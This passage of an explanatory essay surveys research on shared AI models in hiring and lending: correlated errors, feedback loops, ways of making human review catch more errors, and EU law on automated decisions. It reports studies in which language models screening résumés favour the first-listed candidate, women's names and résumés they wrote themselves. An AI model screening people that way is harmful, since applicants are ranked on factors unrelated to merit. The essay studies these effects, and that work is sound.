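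If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would usually get that recruiter's first choice. The proof assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, either one's first choice is better on average than either one's second choice. It also assumes that a firm does better when the firm that hires before it uses a less accurate ranking. Under these assumptions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to its recruiter, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their recruiters.

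In a small example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard way to represent rankings with random errors. The recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Both firms choose the algorithm, and the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% if both had used recruiters. The average combined value of the two hires is only slightly lower, at 4.47 instead of 4.48, and the loss disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time.

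Later theoretical work also suggests that the loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds this loss and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of just following it.

These models concern the quality of the people hired. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to applicants in real decisions, using records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and a model compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. The paper counts applicants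 as rejected if the model did not recommend them, because each job attracted 2,404 applications on average and managers were unlikely to look at the others.

Ten percent of people who applied for four jobs received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. If each job had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough, but the actual rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' benchmark, which allows for differences between jobs. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten jobs, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

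The vendor kept each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at every employer. But some applicants may have suited few of the jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality. They point out that in an earlier study, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, rejections followed the pattern expected if employers decided independently. That comparison is weakened by the earlier study's design, which made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing and so gave employers little reason to agree about them, with or without a shared algorithm.

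The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models to simulate applying for everything. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was rejected by all of them. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Different models that make similar mistakes

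Employers could buy from different vendors, but this helps only if the vendors' models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

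Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 language models rated real résumés and each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have got none. All the employers advertised the same job, and some applicants were presumably unsuitable for it, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

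The measure of similar mistakes also has a weakness, because its 33% benchmark assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely. Suppose that three-quarters of the models that miss a question give the same wrong answer and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unrelated models would then agree 59% of the time when both were wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same kind of data, allowing for difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it reversed.

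Jo and colleagues don't conclude that the models are independent. If all the models share a weakness, the questions they fail will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the weakness. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and the similarity appeared only when they added models from other companies. Whether the models learned from the same data or the chargehand's job title is just a hard word, a different vendor won't help him if every model misreads it, but a recruiter who knows the word would.

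Different AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes/no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means exactly proportional, so the average of three forecasts gives about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Some correlation is unavoidable, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, but Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on a forecasting website, though the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one estimated.

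In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés. Models that disagree this often can still share errors, because they can differ on many ordinary applicants and all misread the same unusual résumé.

### Preferences that many models share

Audits, in which researchers feed a system controlled inputs, have found preferences unrelated to merit. For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of closely matched, AI-written CVs for 70 occupations and asked which candidate was better. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favoured the first candidate individually. All 22 also favoured women's names, which they chose 56.9% of the time even though Rozado swapped the names so that both sexes had the same CVs.

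The preference about names can affect the same applicant at every employer, because the applicant's name stays the same. The preference about list order harms the same people repeatedly only if employers sort their lists in the same way, for instance alphabetically by surname. If each employer shuffles its list, someone who loses out at one firm may benefit at the next.

Models can also favour their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several models write their own versions. The models then compared the versions. After controls for quality, the main models' bias towards their own text over human writing was 67% to 82%, on a scale where zero means no preference. The bias was less consistent when the other text came from another model, and GPT-4o showed no consistent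 preference.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If 10 in 100 applicants with human-written résumés made the list, about 12 to 16 in 100 of those who used the employer's model would. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

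Presentation can affect a model's decisions even when authorship is not at issue. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, changed the wording, structure and polish of résumés without changing the evidence of competence. They found that a model could be good at identifying stronger candidates and still give unstable decisions when the presentation changed.

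Such preferences probably decide between similar candidates more often than they put a weaker candidate ahead of a clearly stronger one. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 96% of the time from pairs of résumés built so that one candidate was plainly better qualified. But when two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose. A recruiter would find it hard to catch this kind of bias, because nothing in either candidate's file would make the choice look like a mistake.

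### Copied records

Errors can also spread through paperwork, though this is hard to measure. Suppose a bakery owner agreed a two-month payment holiday with her bank in 2024. A year later, she asks a broker to find her a loan. The broker's AI reads her statements and wrongly writes "two missed payments in 2024". The broker pastes this line into the application form, which has no space for the source.

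The form reaches a loan officer at a lender. The lender's own model gives the bakery a low score based on it. The officer now has a broker's statement and a model's score that agree. She refuses the loan and records the reason as "poor repayment history".

Some months later the bakery asks a flour supplier for 60 days to pay. The supplier's credit manager gets the broker's form, the low score and the refusal. All three depend on one misread statement, but because they come from a person, a model and a lender, the manager counts them as three separate pieces of evidence and demands cash on delivery.

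The error became harder to catch at each step. The broker had the bank statements and could have checked the line in a minute. The loan officer had the claim but would have had to ask for the statements. If the supplier had received only the score and the refusal, its credit manager wouldn't have known which claim to check. The loan officer and the credit manager could each have reasoned sensibly from the information they had. If the owner later persuades the broker to correct his form, the lender won't change its score and the supplier won't change its decision unless somebody tells them.

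The first step does happen. One of the American recruiters interviewed about generative AI passed AI summaries to a hiring manager who rarely opened the transcripts. It is not known how often such summaries are later mistaken for independent evidence.

Asking the same AI again is a weak safeguard. In the simulation in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten copies that read the broker's line instead of the bank statements would probably have even less, because they would share the false premise as well as the model.

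### Retraining on earlier decisions

The logistics firm recorded its rejection of the chargehand as a human decision. If the vendor trains the next version of its software on the firm's decisions, his rejection will count as a recruiter's judgement that people like him don't suit the job. The new version will then learn from the software's own mistake, which the recruiter's click appeared to confirm.

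Training on job performance instead of recruiters' decisions avoids this, but mistaken estimates can still last because of selective labels, and those that are too low tend to last longer than those that are too high. Suppose 60% of a firm's usual recruits do well and 70% of former chargehands would. The firm tries four chargehands and, by bad luck, only two do well. Its model now estimates their success rate at 50% and stops recommending them, so the firm hires no more chargehands and the estimate never changes. If all four had done well, the firm would have hired more and corrected the overestimate.

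If the true success rate of chargehands is 70%, a firm that tries four of them will see two or fewer succeed about 35% of the time. If five firms each run their own trial, all five get a result this poor and stop hiring chargehands only 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one firm keeps hiring them and can go on learning. If the five firms pool their data in one model, they have 20 people to judge by, and the observed success rate falls below 60% only 11% of the time. Pooling makes each firm less likely to be misled, but when the pooled data are misleading, every firm stops hiring chargehands and none collects the data that could reveal the error.

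Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, find the same effect in a simulation and think it may be the best objection to shared algorithms. In their simulation, people take turns choosing between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. They fail to identify the better option more often when everyone shares one record than when separate groups keep their own. A model could avoid this by recommending some people whose performance is hard to predict, but an employer with one vacancy has little desire to take that risk for the benefit of later employers.

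The evidence that this happens in hiring is indirect. At pymetrics, the models were trained on at least 50 current employees in each role, so rejected applicants could not serve as examples of success. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether errors built up from one version of a model to the next. In principle, a reviewer can break the feedback loop by overriding rejections, because the firm can then see how people the model rejected perform in the job. If she approves nearly all of the model's recommendations, the firm rarely gets that information, and most mistaken rejections stand.

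### Lenders and financial stability

A lender whose model overrates restaurants makes bad loans, and its rivals' better results may reveal the mistake. But if most lenders' models share the error, restaurants get too much credit across the whole market, and many default at the same time when their sales fall.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation across major economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike and worsen market stress. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misallocate credit. Both were describing what could happen, not bad loans that shared AI models had already caused.

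Lenders have made shared errors without today's AI. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' increasingly similar ways of assessing credit "failed spectacularly" when economic conditions changed. This precedent makes the regulators' scenario plausible, but it can't show how much AI adds to the risk.

The same problem can arise inside one firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents each build a portfolio by a different method. It warns that if the agents share one language model, their apparent diversification could be "a single hidden bet". The agents build portfolios with fixed mathematical methods, which reduces this risk. But they also review one another's work, and a shared model could lead them to miss the same errors. This too is a warning from the system's designers,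 not a measured loss.

### Why a shared error can be easier to fix

The calculation with five employers assumes that each firm rejects applicants by a fixed standard. Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms with vacancies usually fill them, so when a shared model wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the job. A shared model then affects who is unemployed more than it affects the number of unemployed people.

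Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of this argument. When the number of jobs was fixed and all employers used the same model, the people who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when employers shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when their rankings were unrelated. A shared model therefore gave less of an advantage to people with the time to send many applications. But sharing a model was the worst of the model-based arrangements at getting the best-rated applicants into work.

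Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that the same people would lose out year after year, because any decent algorithm will respond to new experience and qualifications. But it has to read them correctly. If the software can't interpret the job title "chargehand", another five years in that job would not help the applicant.

Their strongest practical point is that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm. In the pymetrics records, for example, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants across all jobs, which is above the 80% threshold below which American regulators may start to investigate. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, they found that about 11% of jobs fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. They could do this because one company held comparable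 records for 156 employers. But a central record is not enough, since the company's own researchers had earlier combined the jobs in their analysis and missed the problem.

A vendor that learns what "chargehand" means can correct its software once, run every stored application again and list the people whose scores change. Employers would still have to contact those people, and many of the jobs would be gone. A thousand recruiters who each misjudge chargehands for their own reasons would be much harder to correct. An employer would have to find and retrain them one by one, and could not rerun the decisions one of them made while skimming 170 summaries in an afternoon.

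## Which changes to the review process catch more errors

A vendor can correct a misread word for every employer at once, but only after somebody notices the mistake. Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers notice more mistakes, including warnings, explanations, forced pauses, monitoring by managers and smaller caseloads. A fair test has to count the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change as well as the errors they catch.

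Suppose the recruiter who catches 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 5% of right ones takes a course on the dangers of AI. Afterwards she catches 50% and wrongly overrides 8%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she now misses 50 errors per 1,000 applications instead of 60, but she wrongly overrides 72 right outputs instead of 45, so total errors rise from 105 to 122. She objects more often, but by the measure that signal detection theory uses, she is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

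### Warnings, training and responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) tested two kinds of instruction on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played HR professionals. They chose five of ten applicants to head a marketing department, then five of ten to manage a branch of a psychosocial facility, with up to ten minutes for each task. A dashboard rated the applicants, and each set of ratings contained three planted errors. Two applicants who lacked an essential requirement were rated too high, and one was rated too low because the dashboard did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by clicking through to the applicants' details.

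One group read a plain description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. The third group read instead that European data protection law required them to check the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

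The warning made people look harder. In the first task, those who had read it opened 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the group with the plain description. In the second, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 without the warning. But they did not clearly choose better applicants. They made 4.39 correct choices out of five in the first task, compared with 4.10 without the warning, and 4.39 in the second, compared with 4.46. Neither difference is statistically significant. The score reflects both kinds of mistake, because picking an unsuitable applicant meant leaving out a suitable one.

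The notice about responsibility did not change how much people checked or whom they chose, though people who read it said they felt more responsible.

With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, and participants who already chose correctly more than four times out of five had little room to improve. But it shows how a firm could misjudge a training course. Participants who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, so a manager might conclude that recruiters only need to open more pages. The warning led participants to do so but didn't detectably improve their choices, perhaps because the people who open the most pages are also better at the task. Participants who had read the warning also rated their own performance higher (4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7), so a feedback form would have made the warning look successful.

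Experiencing a system's failures during training may work better than reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite process-control experiments in which people who had this experience checked the system more carefully afterwards. They also cite flight-simulator research in which holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias. But a recruiter who opens more pages about a candidate has no gauge that shows whether the AI's advice is right, and may still not understand a qualification such as the Magister degree.

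Other kinds of instruction have worked no better. Guidance on using GPT-4 did not help the Boston consultants with the brand case, and taking the implicit association test did not detectably protect people from a biased AI.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

Explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. This finding comes from five studies with 731 participants in total, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots. The paper also cites evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong.

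In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested explanations that were hard to check. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and let them change their answers after seeing an AI's. The model was right 98% of the time before the researchers altered its inputs so that it judged only half the cars correctly. A random half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had moved the AI's estimate.

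Across the twelve cars, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once on average and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice left them slightly worse off. The researchers conclude that explanations can increase overreliance. They argue that people who understand an AI's reasoning trust its competence more and feel that it carries more of the responsibility, and that both make them more willing to follow it when it is wrong.

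Participants who found the AI more transparent switched more often to both wrong and right answers, and overall the two links were about equally strong (0.173 and 0.174 on a standardised scale). They seem to have been more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. That doesn't help when the AI is right half the time, but with the original model it would probably have improved their decisions a great deal.

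It is also doubtful that the explanations caused the wrong switches. The researchers randomised who saw explanations but could not randomise how transparent people found the AI, and someone who already trusts AI may both call it transparent and follow its advice. The paper's correlations imply that people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more wrong switches and about 0.1 more right ones over the twelve cars than people who did not, but both differences could be due to chance.

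These results probably differ from the more favourable ones because the explanations let people check different things. People can't judge whether a car is worth $15,000 from knowing that its brand lowered the AI's estimate. But in Wang, Zhang and Lu's loan experiment, evaluators could compare the algorithm's reasons with its recommendation and sometimes see that the two didn't fit.

The explanation "no supervisory experience" would be useful to the recruiter if it linked to the part of the CV the software relied on. She could check it in seconds, though she would still have to know what a chargehand does. A chart showing that work history took twelve points off the candidate's score would give her nothing to check. There is little reason to hide part of the AI's working to make her think. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which showing people part of a solution reduced their reliance on wrong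 answers, but showing them all of it worked better.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses so that they don't act on a first impression. Designers of AI systems have borrowed the idea under the name "cognitive forcing functions". They may withhold the system's recommendation until the user has committed to an answer, or ask the user why the recommendation might be wrong.

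*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research in which cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. People also found the most effective designs the most frustrating and cumbersome, so staff will probably look for ways around them. Employers also need to know how these designs affect the use of correct advice, because people who hesitate over wrong advice may hesitate over correct advice too.

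However, *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry, particularly among people who score low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. If that holds generally, these designs may be least able to help the reviewers who are most likely to copy the AI.

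In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories, using a decide-first design. For each of 50 images, the worker chose a category, then saw the AI's choice and could switch if the two differed. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time.

In his control group, workers were right 55% of the time at first and 79% after seeing the AI's answers, still six points below the AI alone. Nobody saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from this experiment whether deciding first helped workers or made them stick to their original choices. Workers spent about 21 seconds on the first choice and another 10 when the AI disagreed, so showing them the AI's answer at the start could save much of those 21 seconds.

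The recruiter doesn't have time to decide on all 200 applications before seeing their scores, but she could do so for a random sample. The firm would then have a record of her independent opinions, which it now lacks.

### When a manager can see who follows the AI

Almog mainly tested whether workers would use the AI differently if an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. An HR specialist scored every worker, and about 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw what percentage of each worker's final answers were right and, for a random two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers what the specialist would see, and that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI.

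Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their reliance on it was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy was 79.1% in the private condition and 76.4% in the visible one. If they had accepted all the AI's answers, they would have got about six more images per 100 right in the private condition and about nine more in the visible one.

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched less, but they were no better at recognising the AI's errors. Almog checked this by randomly cancelling 14% of the switches made by the group whose reliance was private. That reduced the private group's gain from the AI to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the visible group gained. The visible group also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

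Half the workers whose reliance on the AI was visible also learned that the HR specialist knew about their good record on the platform, but this reassurance did not change their behavior. They had some reason to fear that relying on the AI would make a bad impression. When Almog later rehired some of them and paid them to predict other workers' accuracy, they lowered their predictions slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer.

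A bank that worries about loan officers accepting every model recommendation might show managers how often each officer overrides the model. Almog's results suggest that officers would then override more often without getting better at choosing which recommendations to override, which would raise total errors if the model is good.

Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model predicts the opposite reaction from a reviewer who fears being wrong alone. The difference may depend on what the manager sees. Officers who follow the AI look lazy when the manager sees a count of agreements, but those who override it look reckless when the manager sees a list of overrides that went badly. A manager who saw how often an officer caught the AI's errors and how often they overrode correct advice would have much less reason to reward either habit, but the bank can calculate those rates only from cases where it knows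 the right answer.

### Dividing the cases between people and the AI

An organisation can let the AI decide some cases and leave the rest to people, instead of trying to improve how people use AI advice. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows why this might work better. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

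The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did better when the AI was confident that the patient did not have the condition, and worse when the AI was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved their accuracy.

The radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and double-counted the evidence in the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, as a result, either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone, and that a radiologist with AI advice would rarely be the best choice.

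*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a four-step method for finding the best division of work between people and AI, and tests it on fact-checking.

1. They had GPT-4o estimate the chance that each of about 42,000 statements, drawn from Wikipedia, was true. They then used the known answers to adjust these ratings, so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% really were true.
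2. They showed the ratings to 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements, could search the web and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. This gave them V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see a rating of x.
3. They compared V(x) with the accuracy of the AI alone. If the AI rates a statement 81% likely to be true and the system simply accepts "true", it will be right 81% of the time. In general its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best policy gives each statement to whichever does better at that rating.
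4. They tested the resulting policy, along with several alternatives, on about 2,000 new people.

Three points on the estimated curve show how the division works:

| AI's rating (chance that the statement is true) | AI alone is right | People who see the rating are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its rating was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The selected policy therefore has people decide the statements within that range, about 45% of the total, after seeing the AI's rating. The AI decides the rest.

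The results also favored showing people the AI's exact rating rather than a vaguer one. V(x), how well people did when shown a rating of x, was roughly U-shaped. This means that people did at least as well with two exact ratings, such as 50% and 90%, as they would have done with the average of 70% for both statements. A vaguer rating might have kept people more attentive, in line with Dell'Acqua's argument that a better AI makes recruiters less attentive. People did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its rating was 50%, but the benefit of the more precise information outweighed the lost effort.

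The second experiment gave these results:

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's rating | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the rating | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three broad ratings | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without the rating | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the rating | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

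The selected policy, in the last row, was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing everyone the AI's rating, and it took less than half the human time. When people saw the rating for every statement, they introduced about one more error per 100 statements than they corrected. Under the selected policy, they corrected 1.6 more than they introduced. Showing them the rating for the statements they still decided added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, so nearly all the gain came from choosing who decided each statement.

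The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the AI produced it or which other cases the AI has removed. This is not quite true, since people without the rating did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people. But all the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. An organisation could therefore collect data under one arrangement and estimate how others would perform without trying each one.

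The fact-checkers lost accuracy mostly because they trusted themselves too much. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists were not overconfident, but they gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, professionals such as recruiters would need evidence of the AI's accuracy, while amateurs would need to see their own mistakes.

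A more accurate AI leaves less for people to do. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Sol rated 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements correctly. If people saw its ratings and made every decision, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. The best policy would give people 14% of the statements to decide and reach 86.7%. The predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's ratings as others had responded to GPT-4o's two years earlier. The 86.4% figure probably understates Sol's accuracy, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked.

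### What a person loses when no one looks

Under the selected policy, no one reviews the statements that the AI decides, so none of its errors on them are caught. If the AI is 90% sure about each of 100 statements, about ten of its answers are wrong and all ten go through. The researchers accept this because human reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected. A lower total is little comfort, though, to someone whose case is one of the ten.

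The AI can also do much worse for some groups than its average accuracy suggests. Software that is right about 90% of the applicants it confidently rejects might be right about only half of those with unusual job titles. It could wrongly conclude that the chargehand had no supervisory experience and be very confident that he was unsuitable. Under the policy, his CV would then not reach the person who might have spotted the mistake. His only protection would be an appeal, and in Michigan few of the people accused of fraud appealed.

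Still, the chargehand would lose little if the firm openly let the software reject some applicants. The recruiter in the example clicked without opening his CV, so his review was only nominal. If she spent the time she saved on uncertain cases and on a random sample of the rejections, he would have a better chance than he did in her batch of 170.

A firm would find it harder than the fact-checking researchers did to decide which cases the software should handle without review. The researchers knew which statements were true, so they could calibrate the ratings against the facts and measure people's accuracy at every rating. An employer sees only how the people it hired perform, a problem called selective labels, so it could calibrate its ratings only on them. A rating of 10% might therefore be badly wrong for the applicants whom the software would reject without review.

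Reviewers may welcome a narrower task. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's weak points or making sure borderline cases were graded fairly. The workshops didn't measure how many errors participants caught, and reviewers who look only at borderline cases will miss errors the AI makes with confidence.

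### Checks on the reviewers

Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight. One person might correct individual outputs while others monitor the system's results over weeks and compliance staff can demand changes. In a hospital, for instance, a senior radiologist might audit colleagues' decisions. The plan is reasonable but unproven, since they also say that researchers don't yet understand the conditions that make oversight effective.

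A firm could measure a recruiter's catch rate by planting errors in her normal work. Kupfer and colleagues suggest doing this and telling reviewers when they miss an error, though they did not test the idea. Suppose the firm puts a false line into 50 summaries over several months and the recruiter catches 30. Her catch rate on these is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The firm would also need some carefully verified summaries to see how many correct ones she changes. It would have to remove the planted errors before any decision took effect.

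Planted errors have two drawbacks. First, they make errors more common in the recruiter's work, so she may object more readily to both right and wrong outputs, as in X-ray screening. Second, the firm can plant only errors whose right answer it knows. It can delete five years of supervisory experience from a summary, but it can't plant a wrong score for how well someone would run a shift, because it doesn't know the right score.

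A second recruiter could read a random sample of the applications that the first one rejected. Reading 17 of the 170 CVs in the batch would give a one in ten chance of including the chargehand's. The sample would be more useful for estimating how often the firm wrongly rejects people than for rescuing any one applicant. The second recruiter should not see the score, the summary or the first decision, or he may accept the same false premise. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so simply adding another person may achieve little.

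Reviewers could also learn from outcomes. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident, but every group got this feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. Feedback in hiring would be slower. Because of selective labels, it would also cover only the people a recruiter hired, so she might learn to reject more. To find out that she had been wrong about someone like the chargehand, she would need a planted error, a colleague's second reading, or an employer willing to hire a few people the software had marked down.

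## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The logistics firm recorded the chargehand's rejection as a human decision, and that entry can have legal consequences. Under some rules, the law on automated decisions does not apply if a person was involved. Other rules require a firm to provide a reviewer, either for every decision or when the applicant asks for one. None of the rules described here sets a minimum catch rate or a limit on false overrides. They require the reviewer to have, for example, authority or training, on the assumption that the reviewer will then catch enough errors.

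### Solely automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

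Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated even if a person clicks to approve it. Human oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The recruiter had the authority to invite any of the 170 applicants she rejected in a batch, but she looked only at their summaries, so her click probably wouldn't count as human oversight.

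The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline. It argued that it merely supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it hadn't calculated it.

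The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The refusal rate is a sensible thing to check, because loan officers who nearly always refuse people with low scores can't be correcting many wrong refusals, whatever their reasoning. But this check can miss a weaker influence. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not rely heavily on the AI's grades, yet the generic AI still shifted their choices against women.

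A Dutch appeal court required Uber to prove that its human review was real. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had made the decisions. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber hadn't shown that the staff's part was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The drivers had no access to Uber's internal records, so they could not have proved that the review was empty.

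### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness and decide who can receive public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the employer or lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

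Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards. In *Check the box!*, neither a warning about errors nor a notice about legal responsibility clearly led participants to choose better applicants.

Article 14 also mentions the risk that reviewers will rely too much on AI advice, but not the risk that they will rely on it too little. A vendor could train recruiters to distrust its system and cite the training as evidence of compliance, although the recruiters might then override more correct outputs than before. In the hiring and lending experiments, some professionals lost accuracy or money because they used good advice too little.

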